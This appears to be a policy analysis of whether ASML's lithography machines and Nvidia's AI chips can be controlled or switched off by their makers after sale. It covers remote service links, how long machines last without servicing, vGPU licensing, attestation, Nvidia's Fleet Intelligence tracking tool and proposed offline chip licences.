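ASML's support also does not depend heavily on the remote link. Its engineers resolve about 95 percent of issues locally, according to its annual report for 2025, and its older machines ran for years before the link existed. ASML employee Jurgen Zijlstra was looking for a remote connection from 1999 and introduced the present one to customers in 2005 or 2006, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, his speaker biography from the industry association SEMI.

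None of this rules out a slow timer. An EUV machine could need a permission that lasts several weeks and that ASML renews during servicing. This would be a form of licence expiry, and short outages would never reveal it. There is no evidence that such a timer exists, but ruling it out would require a long period offline.

Whether the machines can run offline also matters for proposals to use the switch in peacetime. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, believes that the machines have remote off-switches. In Omroep Brabant's *Actiegroep over ontsporende AI*, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, said that the Netherlands therefore has an "international stop button" for new AI chips in Veldhoven, ASML's home town. He offered no evidence, and ASML responded only by calling for dialogue between governments, industry and researchers. If the machines can run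 offline, TSMC or Samsung could prevent a shutdown by disconnecting them as soon as it suspected one was coming.

Chinese fabs could do the same with their DUV machines. The number that use secureWISE isn't public, but those that do can refuse a session in the same ways as a fab in Taiwan, and years of export controls have given Chinese chipmakers reason to be suspicious.

### Would the switch work in a war?

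A remote stop would be easiest while TSMC still controlled its fabs, because its staff could approve ASML's session. But TSMC would hardly need a remote stop then, because its staff could also turn the machines off themselves.

An invader who seized the fab would take over every control TSMC had. After the publicity of 2024, the occupiers would probably unplug the secureWISE server as one of their first steps.

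That leaves the time between the staff's departure and the occupiers' arrival at the server, which could be minutes or days. No operator would be there to approve a stop, so an ASML engineer would need a command that the fab had authorised in advance. Gerhardt's "authorized commands" would matter most in this period, if they include stopping the machine.

The command would also need a working route. Taiwan's connections to the rest of the world run mostly through undersea cables, which an attacker might cut before landing troops. An older data sheet, Telit's *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment secureWISE*, lists network hubs in New York, London and Taiwan, and PDF Solutions now reports eight worldwide. A hub in Taiwan would be of little use to an engineer in the Netherlands without a connection between them. A stop command is tiny compared with the data a machine produces, so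 a satellite link could carry it, but no public source reports that ASML or TSMC has arranged one. The fab's local network and the machine's computers would also need power.

ASML could get around cut cables by making the machines stop when they lose contact for too long. But China could then shut down TSMC's fabs without invading, by cutting the cables and waiting. A longer time limit would protect TSMC better but would also give an occupier longer to use the machines. TSMC would have good reason to reject any version of this design.

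Having TSMC's staff or ASML's local engineers disable the machines before they left would be more dependable than a remote stop. They wouldn't need a connection to the Netherlands, and they could check that it had worked. But somebody would have to give the order in time, and they would have to carry it out during an invasion. If they didn't, and the remote stop failed too, the occupiers would have working machines and whatever spare parts were in the building.

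## How long do chipmaking machines keep working without their maker?

A lithography machine that isn't shut down remotely still wears out and needs ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep printing accurately. If ASML withdrew both, the DUV machines in Chinese fabs would probably keep running for months but print noticeably worse after about a year. This rough estimate rests on the judgement of a few experts rather than the experience of a fab that lost ASML's service.

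### What the engineers maintain

A DUV machine gets its light from a gas laser and shrinks the mask's pattern onto the wafer through a column of lenses. Chinese fabs make their advanced chips on immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer. Most of these parts wear with use. Electrical discharges erode the electrodes inside the laser, the light slowly damages the lenses, and the stages that move the mask and wafer lose accuracy as their parts age.

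Engineers replace worn parts, clean and adjust the optics, and install new software. They also have to recalibrate the machine after a repair, because a new stage or sensor has slightly different errors from the old one, so the software's existing corrections no longer fit.

Without the maker's support, a part that fails outright stops the machine until the fab finds a replacement part. Gradual wear is harder to notice because the machine keeps printing. Its overlay, the accuracy with which it places each layer on the one below, gets worse, and more chips on each wafer fail. The fab can protect its yield by recalibrating more often or running the machine more slowly, but then it prints fewer wafers.

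### Why advanced chips would suffer first

Older types of chip tolerate modest overlay errors, but advanced chips made on DUV machines don't, because they rely on multipatterning, which exposes the same layer several times, and each exposure can be misaligned. According to an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, a chip of the 7-nanometre class goes through more than 80 lithography steps. A DUV machine has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each.

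Wear on a lithography machine reduces yield more when a fab exposes each layer several times. Suppose a chip has twelve critical layers, and each exposure has a 99 percent chance of being accurate enough for the chip to work. With one exposure per layer, 89 percent of the chips work. With three exposures per layer, all 36 must be accurate, and 70 percent of the chips work. If wear lowers the chance for each exposure to 97 percent, the yield falls to 69 percent with single exposures, a loss of about a fifth of the good chips, and to 33 percent with triple exposures, a loss of more than half. Real errors are not independent, and a fab can strip and repeat a bad exposure if it catches the mistake in time, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

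SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has little room for its machines to perform worse. American Affairs reported that SMIC pushes its ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that in SMIC's newest process, which is 5-nanometre class, as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

ASML's oldest machines show how long a machine can last when the work is easier and parts are available. Powers (2023), in an article for ASML, said that refurbishment had kept about 95 percent of the company's PAS 5500 series, some 1,800 machines, in use. A fab that lost ASML's service could move a worn machine from advanced chips to simpler ones. Its AI chip production could therefore fall sharply while most of its machines kept running.

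### How fast would output fall?

The most specific estimate, 12 to 18 months, comes from a November 2026 IO+ article and can't be traced to an original source. The article credits POLITICO for its main news, the Dutch government's rejection of the MATCH Act, but not for this figure. It also doesn't specify how far yields would fall.

Eleven months earlier, *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a similar estimate, predicting that a cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's DUV immersion machines in just a year. The think tank based this partly on an unnamed chip manufacturing expert, who said that ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute also gives six months, but both figures may come from the same person.

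A machine with a six-month service interval may keep working for longer than six months without service. Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the lithography industry, wrote in *Lithography* in 2024 that ASML's immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part. Graphien estimated that if the supply of parts ended that December, the machines would keep working "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", though each would eventually become useless.

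McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, makes the strongest claim. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a US House committee, he said that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML's service. He gave no time limit, so this is compatible with Graphien's view. McGuire, CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute all want to restrict ASML's service in China, and a quick decline would strengthen their case. Graphien was not arguing for a ban, which is some reason to prefer the slower estimate.

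All these estimates are for DUV machines. EUV machines need more frequent upkeep, according to Bloomberg's sources in 2024, so a captured fab in Taiwan would probably decline faster.

### Did the machines stop in 2025?

The machines did not stop working, but ASML had not stopped servicing them either. The warnings began in 2024. That April, Lim (2024) reported in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* that the United States was pressing the Netherlands to end the servicing of advanced machines in China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters the same month that only a few systems faced limits, and that ASML could service those as long as it used no American content, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

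In August the Dutch government reportedly planned to go further by letting ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best DUV machines in China expire at the end of the year (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). Tom's Hardware warned in *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* that without maintenance and new parts the machines "may become inoperable by 2025". Graphien doubted that the plan would end all servicing, because Dutch licences covered physical goods but not technical services.

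ASML evidently kept servicing machines in China. A full ban was still only a proposal in November 2025, when McGuire said that firms from allied countries still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei. CNAS reported in December 2025 that ASML "actively services" machines in China, and its *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (April 2026) repeated this.

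The forecast remains untested because its condition was not met, and the machines' survival through 2025 doesn't show that they can keep working without ASML. There may have been smaller restrictions. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions "often discreet" steps by the Netherlands and Japan to restrict supply and service at advanced Chinese fabs. ASML may also be repairing some machines without upgrading them.

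Graphien expected ASML to look for a compromise that would keep the Chinese machines running but make them less accurate. Much of the past improvement in overlay came from software, such as better correction algorithms or extra measurements. ASML could remove some of that improvement with an update sent from its own factories, and restore it if the rules changed. There is no report that ASML has done this.

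A fab would normally refuse such an update, but ASML could withhold spare parts until the fab installed it. The fab's engineers might then try to undo the change. The American Enterprise Institute says that in December 2024 the US government restricted software that could "jailbreak" DUV machines for multipatterning, and that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own.

### The withdrawal of American engineers in 2022

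The closest thing to a real test involved other companies' machines. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Han and Ke report in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that the American equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began pulling their engineers out of Chinese fabs on 12 October. McGuire says that American companies ended both visits and virtual support at advanced fabs.

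Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, was the best-known customer to lose its vendors' support staff. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of them and paused upgrades to YMTC's machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. YMTC also let some core employees with American citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up may* (2022).

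YMTC's production did not stop. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a story TTNews carried as *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, that the company could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that output was secure for now, but that without help replacing faulty parts, YMTC would eventually have to reduce or even stop production.

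YMTC's progress faltered in the second half of 2023, roughly nine to fourteen months after the engineers left. 3DTested's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* relays an analysis by the research firm TechInsights, which mainly blamed YMTC's inability to buy new machines. The loss of outside help with installing, calibrating and maintaining the machines made things worse. The timing is similar to the 12 to 18 months that IO+ gave for lithography, but the effects of the two causes can't be separated, and being unable to expand is different from having existing lines fail.

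YMTC then worked with Chinese equipment makers on substitutes for parts that wear out in its Lam machines, such as the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place during etching, the South China Morning Post reported. It also bought more Chinese machines. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (September 2024) reported that YMTC's latest memory chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields, and that the company still relied on ASML and Lam for key machines.

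By 2026, YMTC had mostly overcome the controls by finding ways to make memory on less advanced machines, three people told Nikkei Asia, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* reported that the company's first two fabs could process 200,000 wafers a month and that Chinese suppliers had provided more than half of the equipment for a third. Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik* put YMTC's share of the world market at about 14 percent.

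The withdrawal held YMTC back for perhaps two or three years but did not shut it down. This is limited evidence about lithography, because YMTC improves its memory chips mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, not by printing finer patterns. It therefore depends most on etching and deposition, where Chinese equipment makers are strongest, though it still imports its lithography machines. Accounts also differ on whether ASML's engineers left. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2022 that they could no longer assist YMTC, and TechInsights described a complete withdrawal of multinational vendors. But IO+ lists YMTC among the ASML customers whose operations a future service ban would disrupt, which suggests ASML still supports it in some way.

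SMIC's experience is more relevant to AI chips. McGuire describes the SMIC South plant, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, as completely cut off from American technology. The plant kept operating, expanded and improved its yields. McGuire attributes this partly to tools and maintenance from allied countries, so an advanced fab can apparently survive losing its American suppliers if it keeps ASML and the Japanese ones. No Chinese fab is known to have lost all of these suppliers at once.

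### Repairs without ASML

Chinese fabs already do some work on ASML's machines without ASML's help. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that SMIC and other chipmakers had been upgrading older immersion machines with new wafer stages, lenses, sensors and control systems. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, some of the parts came from machines that dealers had dismantled outside China, and others from suppliers working in a legal grey area. Independent engineers installed and calibrated the parts. They included former lithography specialists, who may or may not have worked for ASML.

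These upgrades show that people outside ASML can replace some of a machine's most delicate parts and get it working well enough for production. They don't show that a fab could do without ASML altogether, because ASML was still allowed to do basic maintenance on the same machines. Improving one subsystem while ASML maintains the rest is easier than maintaining the whole machine.

There are signs that China would struggle to maintain ASML's machines on its own. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed an unconfirmed claim in The National Interest, attributed to unnamed sources, that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML machine while taking it apart to copy it and had to ask ASML for help. CNAS also says that China has few top lithography engineers. If ASML left, China would have to choose between having them maintain existing machines and having them develop new ones.

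Spare parts may be easier to find than people. Graphien noted that most parts fit both restricted and unrestricted machines, so under a partial ban a fab could try to order parts for an unrestricted machine and use them in a restricted one. ASML knows where each machine is and could watch for unusual orders. A ban on all parts for China would close this route, but fabs could still turn to the second-hand market. One of the most common immersion models is readily available there, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*.

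The machines are also a stockpile of spare parts. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group whose figures Tom's Hardware reports, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but says that the yearly numbers can't be confirmed from ASML's published accounts and that nobody outside knows how many of the machines are running. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough machines for three years of expansion. If ASML withdrew, they could postpone the expansion and strip the spare machines for parts. This works well for parts that fail at random, but if a part wears out at the same rate in every machine, one taken from a spare would be worn too, unless the spare had never been used.

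A long ban would also give Chinese engineers a reason to learn how the machines work. Critics of the MATCH Act argue that chipmakers would take apart, modify and copy the scanners they have, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Schilling likewise argues in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* that a service ban could help China because its engineers would learn to maintain the machines, with overlay as the main hurdle. YMTC's recovery supports this for etching and deposition, but for lithography it is still a prediction. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that output would keep falling indefinitely.

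### What a slow decline costs

Suppose a fab loses ASML's service and its output of working chips falls steadily to half over 18 months. Average output over the period is 75 percent of normal, so the fab makes 13.5 months' worth of chips and loses 4.5.

A fab's output can halve even if machine availability and yield each fall by less than half. If the machines are available 72 percent of the time instead of 90, and the yield falls from 40 to 25 percent, the fab makes half as many working chips.

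The steady decline is only an assumption, and the result changes a good deal with the shape of the curve.

| What happens to output over 18 months | Months' worth of chips made | Months' worth lost |
|---|---|---|
| It stays normal for 6 months on stockpiled parts, then falls steadily to half | 15 | 3 |
| It falls steadily to half | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| It stays normal for 12 months, then stops completely | 12 | 6 |
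| It falls steadily to half in 6 months, then stays there | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| It falls steadily to nothing | 9 | 9 |

Even in the worst of these cases, the fab makes half its normal output over the period. In the first three months, it loses about eleven days' production if output halves within six months, the fastest initial decline in the table, and about four days' if halving takes 18 months. A government that withdrew service to stop an AI project within weeks would see almost no effect on the supply of new chips.

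The period after the 18 months matters more. If output stays at half of normal, the fab loses another six months' worth of chips each year after that. If its engineers learn to do ASML's work and output climbs steadily back to normal over the next 18 months, the fab loses a total of nine months' worth over the three years.

This assumes that AI chip output falls as fast as the fab's other output. It could fall faster, because advanced chips are more sensitive to machine wear. But a government could also reserve the best machines, the remaining spare parts and the most skilled engineers for AI chips, at the expense of other chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could print many more advanced wafers than Huawei needed for its AI chips in 2025. The estimate starts from the machines' theoretical top speed,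 so the real surplus is smaller. If there is one, China could lose many of its machines before it had to make fewer AI chips.

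## What can an AI chip's maker do to it after the sale?

An Nvidia data-centre GPU depends on its maker much less than a lithography machine does. It needs no recalibration and can run for years without a visit from Nvidia's engineers. It sits inside a server and has no internet connection of its own, so any message from Nvidia has to pass through equipment that the owner controls. Nvidia therefore controls it almost entirely through software, and nearly all of that software works offline. The exception is a licence for splitting GPUs between several users, which Nvidia could decline to renew.

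### Firmware and the processor that runs it

When a server starts, the GPU runs firmware stored on its own board. Nvidia's driver then loads more firmware from the server's disk onto the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that starts and manages the rest of the chip. Nvidia signs all of this firmware.

Owners of Nvidia's newest chips can't avoid this firmware. Nvidia requires its Blackwell GPUs to use its open-source kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux operating system. It lists as a known issue that users can't disable the GSP firmware with these modules installed. Owners can therefore read the source code of part of the driver but still depend on firmware that only Nvidia can change.

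Volunteers who write Nouveau, an independent Linux driver for Nvidia's graphics cards, ran into this limit about a decade ago. Only signed firmware could control the cards' clock speed, and Nvidia hadn't released a version that Nouveau could use. The cards worked with Nouveau but stayed at their low startup speed. An owner who rejected Nvidia's firmware on an AI chip would probably fare worse.

An owner can keep using Nvidia's firmware because the GPU checks the firmware's signature itself, without contacting a server. If Nvidia stopped publishing updates, the old firmware would keep running with whatever bugs it had, and the owner could reinstall it from a saved copy.

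### The driver and CUDA

AI programs use the GPU through its driver and CUDA, Nvidia's collection of programming tools and libraries. Nvidia writes both and offers them for download, and once installed they need no permission to run. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, lists no enforced licence for CUDA on "bare metal" servers, which run programs directly instead of in virtual machines.

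Nvidia's drivers sometimes contact the company's servers. For example, Nvidia lists a known issue in which a Windows driver for virtual GPUs contacts one of its download servers. An owner can block this traffic with a firewall, and a training cluster has little need for it.

Nvidia already stops updating its software for older chips, and they keep working. CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped support for the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, but V100 owners could stay on CUDA 12. The same would happen to a rival that Nvidia cut off, but with much newer chips. Its existing programs would run as before, while new AI software would gradually require CUDA versions the rival didn't have. A large developer could adapt the software itself, though this would take engineers' time.

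Security flaws would also remain unpatched. This matters most where strangers share machines, as in a public cloud, and less in a cluster that one company uses for its own training.

### Licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia does sell one product, its vGPU software, that slows a GPU down when it loses contact with a licence server. The software divides a GPU between virtual machines, which are simulated computers that let different users share one physical server. It can also give one virtual machine the whole GPU, still under the software's control. Each virtual machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down, according to Nvidia's release notes.

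A virtual machine that can't get a licence when it starts runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The software then cuts its computing performance to "an idle level", according to Nvidia's *Licensing*. A virtual machine that already has a licence but loses contact with the licence server has seven days by default before the software restricts it. Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a licence. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says the software also caps unlicensed virtual workstations at three frames per second and disables CUDA on them.

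This is a working vendor-held switch on AI chips, although Nvidia built it to collect fees. It is a form of licence expiry, and it can fail the disconnection test. The effect of going offline depends on who runs the licence server. According to VMware, Nvidia hosts one version, the Cloud License Service, on its own licensing portal. If an owner using that version cut the internet connection, the virtual machines would slow to a crawl after a week. Any that restarted in the meantime would have only the 20 minutes before slowing too.

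The other version, the Delegated License Service, can run inside the owner's data centre. The owner downloads licences from Nvidia, loads them by hand and can change the seven-day period. The GPUs can still reach this server if the internet connection is cut, so they keep running until the licences expire. Nvidia also offers licences tied to a single machine. An owner who expected to be cut off would choose one of these options.

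If Nvidia refused to serve a customer that relied on the cloud version, that customer's virtual GPUs would presumably be idle in about a week. Nvidia's documentation doesn't describe cutting off a whole company or country in this way. The refusal also wouldn't affect most of the chips used to train large models, because companies usually do that training on whole GPUs without vGPU software. According to Rafay, the software enforces licences only on virtual GPUs, not on bare metal or with "passthrough", where a virtual machine gets direct use of a physical GPU. A customer that lost its licences could switch to either arrangement, though it would have to reconfigure its servers and could no longer divide each GPU in the same way.

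On whole GPUs, Nvidia relies on contracts instead. It sells a package of business software, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, by subscription or under a perpetual licence. Some versions of its H100 chip come with a five-year subscription. A customer on bare metal who stopped paying would breach the contract and lose support and new downloads, but the installed software would keep working. Nvidia also requires customers to help it investigate users who break the terms (Nvidia, 2025), but this requirement would do little against a hostile government.

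Legitimate customers sometimes trigger the licensing restrictions by accident. Known issues include virtual machines failing to obtain a licence because their network uses a proxy server or because someone upgraded the driver. A one-week grace period gives administrators time to fix such problems.

| Dependency | What Nvidia controls | What happens if updates stop | Does it keep running offline? |
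|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, including the GSP's | Only Nvidia can sign a new version | The old version runs on with its bugs | Yes |
| Driver | Nvidia writes and publishes it | Security flaws stay open | Yes |
| CUDA | Nvidia writes and publishes it | New AI software eventually needs a newer version | Yes |
| AI Enterprise software on whole GPUs | Contract terms, support and downloads | Installed copies keep working | Yes |
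| Virtual GPUs with a licence server at Nvidia | Each licence and its renewal | No effect while licences continue | No, they slow to idle after 7 days, or 20 minutes after a restart |
| Virtual GPUs with the owner's own licence server | Licences for a set term | No effect while licences last | Yes, until the term ends |

### Attestation

Nvidia's newer GPUs can prove remotely that they are genuine and run unmodified firmware, a process called attestation. The GPU takes measurements of its firmware and settings, which serve as a fingerprint, and signs them with a key that belongs to that chip. Software on the server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia, the service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

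Because the signature comes from inside the chip, an owner can't pass off one GPU as another by editing a file on the server. If the owner altered the firmware, the measurements would no longer match.

A GPU that fails the check can keep running, but its owner could lose business. A bank that rents GPUs for confidential work, for example, might refuse to send its data until they pass. If Nvidia shut a rival out of the service, such customers would have to check the evidence some other way or rent GPUs elsewhere. The rival could still train models on its own data.

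### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now requires some foreign data centres to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that combines attestation with monitoring. It introduced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for spotting overheating, faults and idle chips, and said at the time that the software could read data from GPUs but not change how they worked.

The owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so owners can check what it collects. The agent's manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, gives the commands for stopping it and for "unenrolling" a server, after which the server sends Nvidia nothing. The agent also has an offline mode, in which it writes its data to files on the server instead. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes an online dashboard with pages for inventory, debugging, reports and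 settings, none of which has a control for stopping a GPU.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported in 2025, citing an Nvidia official. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A GPU that answers a server in Singapore in five milliseconds must therefore be within 500 kilometres of it. It could be in a data centre in southern Malaysia but not in China, whose nearest large territory, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

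A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the GPU might be far away, the network might be congested, or the owner might have added delay. The owner can't make the signal travel faster, but could put a different computer near Singapore to answer in the chip's place. A signature from inside the chip prevents this. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely more on software that runs on the owner's server. According to PC Guide, locating a chip by its response time is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address, which usually identifies the country but not the building.

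The dashboard also lets owners group their machines by data centre, state or country. Owners enter these locations themselves, so the entries are not evidence of where a chip is.

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

While the tool was optional, it did little to stop smuggling, because operators using smuggled chips could decline to install it. Jacobs made this objection in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* when Nvidia introduced the tool. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported this and added that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

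The announcement of 30 November went further by requiring "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence in audits by American export-control officials. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia did not disclose any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that the company also gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit.

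Nvidia says the tool covers 100,000 or more GPUs. That is a small part of the total, since Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre GPUs and says it runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service alone. The new requirement will raise the number covered, but mainly among companies that buy openly from Nvidia.

Smuggled chips are harder to reach. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said they had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent such diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. The tool could reveal that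 chips had gone missing from a registered data centre, but whoever had them next would not run the agent.

If Nvidia finds a chip in the wrong place, it can refuse to sell the owner more. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for possible smuggling, on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The listing affected only new supply, and Megaspeed's existing chips kept running.

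### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export limits. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, a hidden way into the chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

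The regulator did not name the experts or publish any technical evidence. It may have been thinking of Bill Foster, the congressman who wants to prevent improperly licensed chips from starting. He had told Reuters that May that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them. But that doesn't mean a tracking system already existed, let alone a way to shut the chips off. Fleet Intelligence came out months later and still can't attest Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20. On 10 August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster repeated the claim that a hardware backdoor could allow a remote shutdown, but it didn't publish a test either.

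Nvidia denied the accusation at once, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, answered it at length in a blog post. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber was also addressing Washington, where the Chip Security Act had raised the prospect of mandatory tracking. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report suggesting that he was addressing American lawmakers in particular.

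Most of Reber's post argues that a kill switch would be a bad idea. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the government access made users distrust it. He compares a kill switch in a GPU to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Hackers could also find and use such a control.

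These are good reasons for Nvidia not to build a kill switch, but they don't show that it hasn't. Reber praises "independent validation" as part of good security but cites no outside examination of the H20. Such an examination could cover the firmware's source code and the chip's design, though it would be hard to rule out every hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

Nvidia's denial of a backdoor is still more believable than the accusation. Hopper chips have been on sale since 2022, and Chinese laboratories have had the chips and a strong motive to find a backdoor, but none has published one. If a hidden shut-off were discovered, Nvidia would probably lose its sales to any country that distrusted Washington. China's government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and doubts about the H20 served that goal.

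Nvidia later told Reuters that "no feature within NVIDIA GPUs" lets the company or anyone else disable them remotely, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The licences for virtual GPUs come close to contradicting this denial but don't, because the licence check is in the software around the GPU, and an owner can avoid it by using the GPU whole. Nvidia's position on tracking has changed more. In 2025 Reber contrasted hardware controls with optional software that users control, and fifteen months later Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some users.

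### Could Nvidia send a harmful update?

Even if Nvidia's chips have no kill switch now, Nvidia could in principle add one with a firmware update, because the GPU accepts firmware signed by Nvidia. The update might stop the chip from starting or slow it down. It might also make the chip return slightly wrong results, which could waste weeks of training before anyone noticed. If the update also blocked a return to older firmware, only Nvidia could repair the chip. There is no evidence that Nvidia has prepared such an update.

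A chip maker would have difficulty getting a rival to install a harmful update. Nvidia offers updates for download, and the operator decides whether and when to install them. Operators of large clusters are cautious even with a vendor they trust, because a new driver can slow or crash a training run. They often stay on one version for months and test a new one on a few machines first.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 GPUs installs each update on 1,000 of them and waits two weeks before updating the rest. If an update disabled chips immediately, the operator would lose 1 percent of them and discover the problem before the rest were affected. Nvidia could get past the trial by delaying the effect. But if the operator takes six months to update the whole cluster, Nvidia would have to release the update at least six months before it wanted all the chips to stop. A government that decided on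 a shutdown during a crisis would be too late, unless the harmful code was already in place.

Nvidia would also have trouble disabling only the rival's chips. It publishes the same software packages for customers around the world, so the harmful code would have to identify the rival's chips, for instance by serial number. Nvidia knows where it shipped each chip but often doesn't know where a smuggled one ended up. A mistake would stop another customer's machines, and anyone who took the update apart might find the code. Customers everywhere would then delay their updates, including the security fixes they needed.

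The chip's maker could more easily reach some operators, such as those that install updates automatically or let an outside company manage their servers. A Chinese company that renters or regulators had warned about Nvidia would be very unlikely to be one of them.

An intelligence agency might instead exploit an unpatched flaw in a driver or in the small controller that manages a server. This would be a cyberattack and wouldn't need Nvidia's help. Withholding updates would make it slightly easier, because flaws would stay open for longer.

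### AMD and Huawei

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, has less control over its AI chips after they are sold. It also signs their firmware, but most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, so a capable owner could maintain it without AMD. AMD has also marketed virtual GPUs without licence fees, so there is no licence to withdraw. Huawei writes the firmware and drivers for its Ascend chips and said in 2025 that it would open the source code of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. Neither company has publicly described a way to stop its chips remotely. The important difference for a Chinese operator is that Huawei answers to Beijing, so a US government order would have no force over the software on an Ascend chip. A foreign buyer of Ascend chips would have to ask Huawei the same questions that Beijing asked about the H20.

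## How would a licence that switches AI chips off work, and would it hold?

An owner can avoid Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs by using the chip without dividing it into virtual GPUs. Offline licensing would prevent this by putting the check in the chip's firmware, so that the chip would stop after a set amount of work unless its owner supplied another signed licence. No company is known to sell an AI chip that works this way. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed a design for one, kept as simple as possible so that a firmware update could add it to chips already on the market.

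### From the request to the stop

In this design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows the chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a number that only the regulator holds. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which the chip can use to check a signature but not to create one.

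1. Every chip has a device number that its owner can read but not change. The owner sends these numbers to the regulator, perhaps with a statement of who is using the chips, where and for what.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs one or more licences for each chip and returns them. The chips don't have to be online for this. The owner of an isolated data centre could apply by email and load the files by hand.
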